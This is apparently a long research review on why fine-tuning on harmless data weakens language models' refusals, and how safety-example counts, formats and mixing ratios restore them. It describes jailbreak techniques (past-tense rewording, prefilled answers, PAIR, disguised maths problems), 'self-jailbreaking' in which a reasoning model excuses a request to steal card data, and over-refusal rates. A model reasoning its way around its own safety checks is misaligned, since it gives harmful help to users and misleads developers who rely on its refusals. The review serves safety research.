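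After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. This rapid relearning suggests that much of the original ability survived. Even without further training, starting each answer with an apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model that had earlier received about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a model that had received 256. The apology result is weaker evidence that the ability survived, since text that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal anyway.

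Guo and colleagues also tested the theory that a few unusual examples cause most of the loss of safety by moving the weights in directions that conflict with it. They trained Llama models on 100 Alpaca examples chosen to minimise this conflict. The original model's harmful-response rate rose to 52.7% with one measure of conflict and 66.7% with another, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Filtering out conflicting examples therefore helps somewhat, but fine-tuning on the remaining harmless data still weakens safety.

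These explanations may apply at different dataset sizes. Guo and colleagues attribute the sudden loss after 100 examples to disrupted routing. They attribute the slower loss at 5,000 examples, when general knowledge also declines, to forgetting. If they are right, a developer with a small dataset should need little extra data to preserve refusals, because the refusals are still mostly intact. However, the evidence comes from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the detailed analysis of their internals covers an unusually harsh training run.

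### Why some models lose more than others

A good safety score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how well a model will refuse harmful requests afterwards. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 extra safety examples, which lowered its harmful-response rate from 6.2% to 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this model gave harmful responses to 85.7% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% for the version without the extra safety training. With about 10,000 extra safety examples, the rate after fine-tuning was 59.6%.

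The content of those earlier safety examples may matter as well as their number. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that a model is more fragile when its original alignment data resemble the new task data. Few developers publish their alignment data, so the researchers had to train their own aligned models. They started from the Llama-2-7B base model and used 52,000 ordinary conversations, together with safety examples made from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts. To measure similarity, they fed each example through a model without safety training and compared the final internal states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For each task, they then trained separate models on the most similar safety examples, the least similar ones and a random selection.

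The table shows harmful-response rates for the models with 5,000 safety examples and for one trained on the whole pool. SAMSum is a set of chat conversations with summaries.

| Safety examples used | Before task training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
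| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The models looked equally safe at first, but after fine-tuning, those trained on the least similar safety examples had lost the least safety. The differences are small, and on a test of roughly 300 requests, a gap of 3 to 5 points could easily be chance. The largest gap, 10.3 points, appeared in a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on SAMSum. With only 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the task, the random selection did worst, which the theory doesn't predict. Using the whole pool helped more than choosing the least similar 5,000 examples.

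Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data similar to a model's alignment data activate the same internal pathways, so training on the task overwrites the weights that encode safety. They checked this by tracking the loss of safety step by step, but they used harmful training data, and even then the differences were only a few points. Similarity probably has a real but minor influence. Most developers couldn't measure it unless they started from a model with published alignment data, such as Olmo 3.

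Pretraining seems to make a larger difference. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same web text. After ordinary instruction tuning that included safety examples, all the models looked about equally safe. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

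The model with standard pretraining complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests. Pretraining on only the safest web pages raised the rate to 43.8%, possibly because the model had never seen harmful material and so hadn't learned how to handle it. Rewriting moderately unsafe pages to explain the dangers, instead of removing them, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst pages reduced it to 25.1%, and also adding educational texts about why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%.

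They also inserted a special marker into harmful passages during pretraining, which brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning. Part of the benefit may come from a search procedure they designed, which steers the model's output away from continuations likely to produce the marker.

A developer can't repeat a model's pretraining but can choose which model to start from. It is uncertain how far these results apply to larger commercial models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the same mathematics problems, and its harmful-response rate rose only from 9.4% to 11.2%, even without these measures. The tests differ, but a widely used small model can evidently be less fragile than Maini's standard one.

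### Harmless data and emergent misalignment

All these experiments measured responses to harmful requests. Whether harmless data also make a model behave badly in other ways seems to depend on how unusual the data are.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning with no harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87% to 79%, a difference small enough to be noise. Before fine-tuning, it gave the aligned answer to 96% of questions that tested for self-interest and 91% of those about human oversight. These scores barely changed, so the training seems to have left its broader conduct intact.

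In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,000 exchanges that express unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. They trained another copy on 200 correct, harmless answers that all involve excrement, such as facts about manure or medical samples. They asked both models each of the eight standard emergent-misalignment questions 150 times and applied the usual thresholds for coherence and alignment.

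The model trained on unpopular tastes gave 918 coherent answers, and 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. The other model gave 1,039 coherent answers, and 47 (4.5%) were misaligned. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite a rate of 4.0% from another study that used deliberately misaligned code.

A misaligned-answer rate of about 5% after narrow fine-tuning is not enough to show that bad examples taught the model bad values. Harmless but odd data can produce the same rate, whether by weakening safety training, by reducing the model's general ability or in some other way. Gupta and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these causes. Some studies exclude answers about the subject of the training data, but theirs doesn't, so a few of the "misaligned" answers may express the odd tastes the model had learned.

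The choice of judge matters almost as much. Gupta and colleagues had two judges score the same answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes, and took each judge's single most likely score instead of a weighted average. 3.7% of the answers counted as misaligned with GPT-4o mini as judge, and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini. Including answers that fell exactly on the thresholds raised the GPT-5 mini figure to 12.9%.

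In an earlier study of emergent misalignment, a model trained on a legal dataset scored 32.7% with the same judge and weighted scoring. That is far above the scores for either harmless dataset, so it is harder to attribute to unusual training data alone. A low rate is best compared with that of a model trained on equally unusual but harmless data and scored by the same judge. Tests of data mixing need the same comparison, because if adding general chat data lowers a score from 6% to 2%, it may only have repaired the side effects of training on unusual data.

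## How many safety examples are enough

The usual answer is a few hundred examples, based on 2023 experiments with models that had no safety training to lose. Since then, one team has largely preserved a reasoning model's refusals with 50 examples, while another has found that 1,000 work much better than 100. The teams tested different kinds of harmful requests, which explains much of the disagreement.

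### Where the few hundred came from

Bianchi and colleagues randomly selected 2,000 questions from a dataset in which hired workers had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each question as an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. The researchers then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained a separate model on each mixture. Results were similar across the three base models they used, which were two sizes of LLaMA and Falcon 7B.

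Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. To compare the mixtures, they trained a scoring model to rate harm from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to lower it substantially. OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same pattern. The scoring model tended to rate harmless, helpful answers as harmful, so the direction of change is more informative than the scores themselves.

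Over-refusal rose as the number of safety examples grew. The model trained with 2,000 of them responded over-cautiously to more than half of the 50 harmless test prompts. The safety examples had no clear effect on general ability. ChatGPT preferred the LLaMA model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 30.2% of the time with no safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000, differences within the margin of error. A developer who measured only harm and general quality would therefore have had no reason to stop adding safety examples.

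The grammatical form of the safety examples also mattered. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the same number of examples reworded as instructions, the models complied more often with malicious instructions. The questions were less effective because their grammatical form differed from that of the test requests.

The result has become a rule of thumb. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites it for the claim that about 5% refusals in the training data often produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In Bianchi's mixture, 5% was about 1,000 examples. A developer with 1,000 task examples would need only 53 safety examples to reach the same share. The experiment never varied the number of ordinary instructions, so it can't show whether the share or the number of safety examples matters.

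### Tests on models that were already aligned

Qi and colleagues mixed Bianchi's safety examples into Alpaca and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch. Training on Alpaca alone had raised the harmful-response rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, all far above the original model's 5.5%. The best and worst mixtures differed by eight answers on a test of 330 requests, so there is no sign that quadrupling the safety examples helped.

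Qi and colleagues had expected some shortfall because the model's original safety came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they doubted that imitating refusals would reproduce it. Alpaca's size may also have mattered. It has roughly 50,000 examples, so even 1,000 safety examples made up only about 2% of the mixture.

They also ran a much harsher test, mixing safety examples with deliberately harmful data. After five epochs on 100 openly harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 91.8% of harmful requests. Mixing in 10 safety examples lowered this to 72.1%, 50 to 26.4%, and 100 to 23.0%. Here, too, the rate leveled off well above the model's original 1.8%.

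Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) got a better result with a narrower task in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and added 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi's collection. The model went through the mathematics problems six times and the safety examples once, so the safety examples made up a quarter of the distinct examples but only about 5% of what the model saw during training.

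Lyu and colleagues also varied the prompt template, the fixed text that a developer wraps around every user's request. The plain template contained only Llama's standard message markers. A second added Alpaca's introductory wording, and a third added Meta's recommended safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful, honest and safe.

They used two new tests. DirectHarm4 has 400 blunt requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models often fail. GSM-Danger has 100 requests that begin like school mathematics problems and end by asking for something harmful. The table shows harmful-response rates when training and testing used the same template.

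| Template | DirectHarm4: original | After GSM8K | With safety examples | GSM-Danger: original | After GSM8K | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.75% | 11.0% | 0.25% | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca wording | 4.75% | 46.4% | 1.25% | 4% | 41% | 13% |
| Safety prompt | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.5% | 0% | 38% | 12% |

The safety examples repaired nearly all the damage on blunt requests, and with two of the templates the model ended up safer than it began. They did not reduce accuracy on GSM8K, which, with the safety prompt, was 34.3% with the examples and 33.5% without them. But the model still answered 12% to 14% of the disguised requests. Most of Bianchi's examples are single-sentence commands, much like the requests in DirectHarm4 and unlike a word problem that turns harmful in its last line.

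Evidence from GSM-Danger is limited because all 100 items disguise the same request, for a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior such as drunk driving, and the results with safety examples come from a single training run. But it shows that a model trained on 2,483 safety examples can pass a direct test and still have lost some of its original safety.

Changing the template after training reduced harmful answers to these disguised requests more than adding safety examples did. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with the plain template and added the safety prompt only when testing. Without any safety examples, the model answered 1.8% of the DirectHarm4 requests and 5% of those in GSM-Danger. Adding all 2,483 safety examples lowered these rates only to 0.75% and 4%. Mathematics accuracy was 30.0% with the changed template, compared with 33.5% when the safety prompt was used in both training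 and testing. Fine-tuned models seem to lose the most safety on inputs formatted like their new training data, so the number of safety examples a developer needs probably depends on the template in use.

### A reasoning model that argues itself out of refusing

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) is the closest published match to the developer's problem. It examines what happens when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned chat model, learns to reason from the 1,000 examples of s1.1, the version of the s1 set with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The examples cover mathematics, science and puzzles, and none concern safety.

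The safety test was StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests. GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. This standard is stricter than Qi's, which counted only answers with the top score. The original model gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and training on s1.1 raised this to 80.2%.

Much of the harm followed a pattern that Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. The model's own reasoning gave an excuse for answering a harmful request, even though the user hadn't worded the prompt to get past its refusals. When the model was asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, its reasoning described the request as a problem but then raised the possibility that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defenses, and the model gave detailed advice. In other cases, the reasoning treated the request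 as hypothetical, or the user as someone writing fiction or doing research.

Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 examples for phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none. The training may instead have taught a general habit of considering other interpretations, which is useful in mathematics but unsafe when a request is harmful. They saw the same behavior in other reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including some trained only by reinforcement learning. These models answered between 60% and 95% of the harmful requests.

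### What causes the self-jailbreaking

The models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. These results are consistent with Guo and colleagues' view that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

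To study that step, Yong and Bach measured two properties of the model's internal state: its readiness to comply and how harmful it took the request to be. They gave the original Qwen model pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one that told it always to help and one that told it always to decline. The average difference between the resulting internal states gave a direction v for each property at each layer. They could then score any later state h at layer l as

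score = ⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / ‖V‖

where the numerator measures how far the state points in that direction, and ‖V‖ is the length of all the layers' directions joined into one vector.

For harmful prompts, the original model had a strongly negative compliance score before it began to answer, and the model trained on s1.1 had a strongly positive one. The trained model was therefore already more inclined to comply before it generated any reasoning.

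They next tested whether the self-jailbreaking sentences make a further difference. In 102 hand-checked cases, they stopped the model at such a sentence, kept the earlier reasoning unchanged, and had it write replacements until one was not self-jailbreaking. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed the compliance and perceived-harm scores by −0.2 and +0.1, respectively.

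These scores are indirect evidence, but two other experiments connect them to behavior. When Yong and Bach pushed the model's internal state back towards "harmful" right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often, and a stronger push produced more refusals. The original Qwen model also answered requests it would otherwise have refused when they added self-jailbreaking sentences to the harmful prompts.

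The sentences clearly contribute, but they can't be the whole cause, because they appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave a harmful answer, across the models in the study. The general rise in compliance seems to be the more basic change, with self-jailbreaking as one way it takes effect.

### Retraining with 50 safety examples

Yong and Bach then fine-tuned the original Qwen model again, this time on the 1,000 s1.1 examples plus a small random sample from STAR-1. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 harmful requests, each with reasoning that checks the request against a written safety policy before responding. With only 50 of these examples, or 4.8% of the mixture, the harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, about the same as before any fine-tuning. Accuracy on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond did not fall.

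They repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested both models on disguised requests as well.

| Test | Qwen: s1.1 only | Qwen: with 50 safety examples | Llama: s1 data only | Llama: with 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain StrongREJECT requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| The same requests in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| The same requests, with the start of an answer supplied | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
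| WildJailbreak, a varied set of disguised requests | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

Fifty examples removed most of the harm on every test, but they worked best on plain requests, the kind they contain. More of the same data would probably not have made the training work as well on disguised requests. Yong and Bach report that a model trained on all of STAR-1 answered 7.8% of the StrongREJECT requests and 21.4% of those in WildJailbreak. The Llama model's results were close to these with a twentieth of the data. Yong and Bach conclude that the training set needs disguised requests as well as plain ones.

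About 37% of the retrained Qwen model's safe answers still followed reasoning that contained self-jailbreaking, such as text excusing the user's request. The safety examples had lowered the model's compliance score but had not stopped it from producing arguments for complying, so its refusals may be less secure than the 4.9% suggests. A developer whose product displays the reasoning would also have to deal with that text even when the final answer is a refusal.

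Yong and Bach cut off the model's reasoning at 500 tokens in the safety tests but allowed 8,000 in the mathematics and science tests, so the safety rates may differ for a model that reasons at length about a harmful request. They also did not test for over-refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on STAR-1, which contains only harmful requests, makes a model refuse harmless ones.

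### Better examples or more of them

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built the set to test whether the small-data approach of LIMO and s1 would work for safety. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with the policy for its category and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o rated the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning, and the researchers kept only the 2,368 with full marks on all three. Finally, they removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 were left.

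They used the set to repair models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and trained them on safety examples alone. The table shows the average rates of safe responses on four tests for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. SafeChain is an older safety set of 40,000 examples with less detailed reasoning.

| Safety training | Safe responses | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
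| None | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| 1,000 from SafeChain | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| All 40,000 from SafeChain | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| 1,000 lower-rated STAR-1 candidates | 83.9% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1 | 93.3% | 57.4% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data raised safety by 3.5 points, while switching to STAR-1's 1,000 better examples raised it by 26. But STAR-1 lowered reasoning accuracy by 3 points, compared with less than 1 for SafeChain. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, STAR-1 raised safety from 68.4% to 96.1% without reducing reasoning accuracy.

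The best format for the safety examples depended on the model. Removing the reasoning from the STAR-1 examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's safety from 93.3% to 79.2%, but raised that of Qwen-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, from 93.8% to 97.5%. For a skill with short, direct answers, such as writing database queries, refusals without reasoning are probably better.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) studied the number of safety examples most directly, in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. In every format they tried, 1,000 examples made the model much safer than 100 did, with a slight rise in over-refusal and no loss of reasoning ability. They recommend about 1,000.

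Zhang, Loye and colleagues used a harder test than Yong and Bach, and different training examples, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The test used 50 harmful questions in three forms: plain, rewritten by a program to be persuasive, and attacked with PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the request in response to the model's replies. For training, they combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and sampled from the results, so a larger set mostly added more disguises for the same questions. It makes sense that this would help against disguised requests.

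The number of updates may also explain part of the difference, because a repair run with fewer safety examples also trains the model less. In batches of 48, 100 examples give only three updates per epoch, while 1,000 give 21. Yong and Bach's 50 safety examples were part of a run on 1,050 examples, so the model still got a full course of training. The learning rate also mattered. Repair at a rate of 0.000001 left the model much easier to attack than repair at 0.000005, and rates above 0.000005 weakened both its safety and its reasoning.

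Even at 1,000 examples, the content of the responses made a large difference. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues used safe responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written without special instructions, the model still answered 20% of the plain questions harmfully and 54% of those under PAIR. They then told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse at once, without looking for other ways to fulfill the request. Training on the resulting responses lowered the rates to 4% and 12%. With only 50 questions, one answer changes a rate by two percentage points, but these differences are too large to be chance.

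They traced part of the problem to a pattern in many of DeepSeek-R1's safe responses, where the reasoning rejects the harmful request but considers going along with its framing, for example by staying in a character the user assigned. Removing every other risky pattern from a set of 250 examples brought no improvement, but removing this one as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. The pattern resembles self-jailbreaking, and safety filters have trouble detecting it because it is not directly harmful.

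### Harmless examples keep over-refusal down

All the main experiments by Zhang, Loye and colleagues included 100 harmless requests alongside the 1,000 safety examples. When they trained without the harmless requests, attacks succeeded only 1.3% to 2.0% of the time, but the model refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests in testing. With them, attacks succeeded 4.0% to 7.3% of the time, and the model refused 6.7% to 12.0% of harmless requests. This supports Bianchi and colleagues' suspicion that their models refused too much because the training data had too few borderline examples like those in the test.

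The improvement is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the 100 harmless training requests and the 150 requests used to measure over-refusal all came from XSTest. No request appeared in both groups, but both groups use the same few kinds of wordplay, such as "killing" a computer process.

Wang, Tu and colleagues give a more cautious estimate. They had GPT-4o write harmless variants of STAR-1's harmful requests and added up to 915 of them to the training set, nearly one for every harmful request. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless XSTest requests answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, so the models still refused about a fifth of them. The rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

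Over-refusal doesn't simply rise with the number of safety examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 10 safety examples made reasoning models almost as safe as 1,000 did, and sometimes safer. But one set of 10 contained only harmful requests with reasoning in the same fixed form. The model learned to refuse whenever it used that form, which led to significant over-refusal.

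In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), increasing the training set from 500 examples to 3,000 made over-refusal nearly negligible. The set contained both harmful and harmless requests, and the extra examples probably helped the model learn to tell them apart. Bianchi's safety examples were all harmful requests, so adding more could only teach the model to refuse.

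The wording of the responses also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on statements of refusal.

### How far the rule holds

For plain harmful requests, "a few hundred" safety examples are probably more than a developer with 1,000 task examples needs. Yong and Bach needed 50 on a task that otherwise removed most of the model's refusals, and Guo and colleagues needed only ten after training on 100 harmless examples. These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they may not hold for larger task sets. In Qi's experiment, which used a larger task set, GPT-3.5 Turbo became four times as likely to answer harmfully as before, even with 1,000 safety examples.

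The rule fails for disguised requests. With either Lyu's 2,483 examples or all of STAR-1, models still gave harmful responses more often to disguised requests than to plain ones. If a model refuses plain requests but answers disguised ones, the developer should change the safety examples before adding more of the same.

Over-refusal depends on how many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones the mixture contains. The developer could reasonably start with 50 to 100 safety examples and at least as many of these harmless requests, preferably from the product's own field. No study here has tested that exact mixture on a narrow task with short answers, so the developer would still have to measure how the model responds to plain harmful requests, disguised ones and harmless requests.

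## How the mixing ratio changes the result

Researchers who have varied the mixture recommend very different proportions. One team found that about 10% alignment data worked best. For safety-training sets, another team settled on 40% general data, and a third advises against adding any. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team varied and measured.

### What the ratio does to the loss

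When a developer shuffles alignment data into the task data, training minimizes the average loss over all the examples:

L_mix = (1 − r)·L_task + r·L_align

Here L_task is the average loss on a task example and L_align the average loss on an alignment example. Dividing by (1 − r) doesn't change which weights give the lowest loss, so training also minimizes

L_task + λ·L_align, where λ = r / (1 − r)

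The weight λ is the number of alignment examples per task example. It is 0.11 when 10% of the data is alignment data (r = 0.1), 0.43 at r = 0.3 and 1 at r = 0.5. Going from 10% to 30% alignment data therefore almost quadruples λ.

Suppose a change to the model's weights would lower the task loss by 0.05 but raise the alignment loss by 0.3 by making refusals less likely. At r = 0.1, this change lowers the mixture loss by 0.015, so training encourages it. At r = 0.2, it raises the mixture loss by 0.02, so training discourages it. The two effects cancel at about r = 0.14.

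An aligned model already assigns a high probability to refusals like its own, so refusal examples in the fine-tuning set have a low loss and barely change the weights at first. As the model becomes less likely to refuse, their loss rises and they change the weights more. This may be one reason why preserving refusals takes fewer examples than teaching them to a base model.

The formula counts each repeat of an example separately. Fifty safety examples shown four times each have the same weight as 200 different ones shown once, but they cover fewer kinds of request.

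### Batches, counts and tokens

Each update uses only a small batch, which may contain no alignment data at all. For a batch of B randomly drawn examples, the chance of this is

(1 − r)^B

With batches of 32, the chance that a batch contains no safety examples is 72.5% at r = 0.01 and 3.4% at r = 0.1. For a developer with 1,000 task examples, 100 safety examples and batches of eight, it is 47%, so almost half of the updates would depend on task data alone. This may be harmless, because most optimizers average over recent updates. But at r = 0.01 the model can go through many updates without any safety examples to counteract the task data, and a high learning rate lets it drift further in that time.

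The same number of safety examples can mean very different ratios. Fifty make up 4.8% of a set with 1,000 task examples but only 0.25% of a set with 20,000. Each epoch includes all 50 in both cases, but the larger set has 400 task examples for each safety example instead of 20.

Shares of examples can also be misleading, because a long response counts for more than a short one when the loss is summed over tokens. Fifty refusals of 100 tokens each, mixed with the 1,000 long reasoning examples of s1.1, would be 4.8% of the examples but only about 0.05% of the tokens. The opposite happens when the task responses are shorter than the refusals. If the developer's database queries average 40 tokens and the refusals 80, then 100 refusals are 9.1% of the examples and 16.7% of the response tokens.

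Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of share for a large commercial mixture. Reflection trained one version of the 501-billion-parameter model for conduct and another for coding and reasoning, then trained the final model on guidance from both. The table shows the main parts of the conduct version's SFT data.

| Data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
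| Coding, science and other data shared with the other version | 57.96% | 56.18% |
| Working with users and tools | 17.33% | 9.99% |
| Conversations with several turns | 15.10% | 24.53% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% |

The average safety example is about a ninth as long as the average example overall. These figures don't show that safety data making up 0.18% of tokens is enough to make a model safe, because the model then went through reinforcement learning, where safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5%. During that stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%.

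The effect of a mixture also depends on the model's size. In an earlier comparison, Reflection AI enlarged the conduct version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or training recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the model's score on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A ratio that makes a small model too cautious may therefore suit a larger one.

### Fixed total or fixed task data

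An experimenter can raise the mixing ratio r in two ways. The first keeps the total number of examples N fixed and replaces task data with alignment data, so the set contains rN alignment examples and (1 − r)N task examples. The second keeps all T task examples and adds T·r / (1 − r) alignment examples. With 1,000 task examples, that means adding 111 alignment examples to reach r = 0.1, 250 to reach 0.2 and 429 to reach 0.3.

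When the total amount of training is fixed, a sweep over mixing ratios shows how best to divide it. Every run has the same number of updates, but a higher ratio also leaves less task data. Any drop in task accuracy may therefore come from the missing task examples, and any gain in safety may come partly from training on less of the data that weakens safety.

A developer who has 1,000 task examples and no reason to discard any needs a sweep that keeps the task data fixed. In this design, a higher ratio also means longer training unless the experimenter adjusts the number of epochs. The best ratio in this sweep may not be the best in one that keeps the total amount of data fixed.

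### Alignment data written by the model itself

The most detailed study of the ratio, *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), kept the total amount of data fixed. Developers rarely have the data that originally aligned their model, so the study used a form of replay, which means mixing data from earlier training, or a substitute for it, into later training. Each model wrote its own substitute data.

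The researchers told the model that it had refused a specific request on a subject such as theft or cybercrime, and asked it to repeat the request. They also supplied the first words of the reply so that the model would continue with the request. They did this 512 times for each of 38 subjects, then removed near-duplicates, off-topic requests and text that was unusually predictable or garbled.

The model then answered its own requests. WildGuard, a safety classifier, typically flagged fewer than 10% of the answers as unsafe. For each flagged answer, the researchers told the model that the request was harmful and had it write a refusal instead. They called these cases "difficult" and the rest "easy", and aimed for equal numbers of each in the training mixture.

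They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday language (HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and one set of medical questions (MedQA). Each mixture had 7,168 to 10,240 examples, and they repeated every experiment three times. For comparison, they used two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, after removing responses labeled unsafe. The table shows harmful-response rates at r = 0.1, averaged over the five tasks and four safety tests.

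| Mixed-in data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| The model's original alignment data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| Self-generated data with refusals added | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

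At the same ratio, Llama's harmful-response rate was 0.58% with one data source and 31.60% with another. Adding the BeaverTails dataset made Llama five times as likely to answer harmfully as it was with nothing added. Fang and colleagues attribute this to poor-quality examples in the public data. Adding Aegis helped three of the models but made OLMo 2, the safest of them, less safe. Adding more of an unsuitable dataset will probably make the problem worse.

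The self-generated data lowered every model's rate below its level before fine-tuning, so it improved safety. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which could have risen. They used WildGuard both to choose which answers to rewrite and to judge the final tests, so the results may look somewhat better than they would with an independent judge.

Task accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. Mistral was the main exception. Its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 52.7% on MedQA and from 82.4% to 73.1% on WinoGrande, though repeated WinoGrande runs varied widely.

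Replacing the unsafe answers with refusals reduced Llama's harmful-response rate far more than leaving them out. The rate was 6.28% with no mixing and only slightly lower, at 5.91%, with the unedited data mixed in. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58%.

The mixture loss helps explain this. If the alignment responses are random samples from the original model, then for each request

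L_align = H(P_θ) + KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ′)

where P_θ and P_θ′ are the response probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models. H is a constant, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. This loss is lowest when the model hasn't changed at all. Unedited answers can therefore only hold the model near its old behavior, including its old mistakes, and at λ = 0.11 they held it weakly. The added refusals train the model to decline requests that it used to answer.

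### The rebound above 10%

Fang and colleagues then varied r from 0 to 0.3 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. They concluded that r = 0.1 was enough to preserve safety. At that ratio, OLMo 2 responded harmfully to 1.67% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 1.38% after fine-tuning on MATH, compared with 2.94% and 3.02% without mixing.

In most cases the rate rose again as r approached 0.3. For Llama on WildJailbreak, this increase was from 0.86% to 8.07% with GSM8K as the fine-tuning set and from 0.62% to 4.54% with MATH. But 8.07% is lower than the 10.50% before fine-tuning and far lower than the roughly 23% with GSM8K and no mixing. A developer who overshot the best ratio by this much would still be better off than one who didn't mix in any data.

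The theory in the same paper gives no reason to expect a rebound. Fang and colleagues use a bound from earlier work on the "safety alignment gap", which concerns how well the fine-tuned model still fits the original alignment data. In outline, it is

gap = O(1/λ) + O(mismatch in requests) + O(mismatch in responses)

The O notation means each term is at most some unspecified constant times the quantity in brackets. The two mismatch terms depend on how far the self-generated requests and responses differ from the original alignment data. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers 1/λ from 9 to 2.3 without changing the other terms, so the bound steadily tightens.

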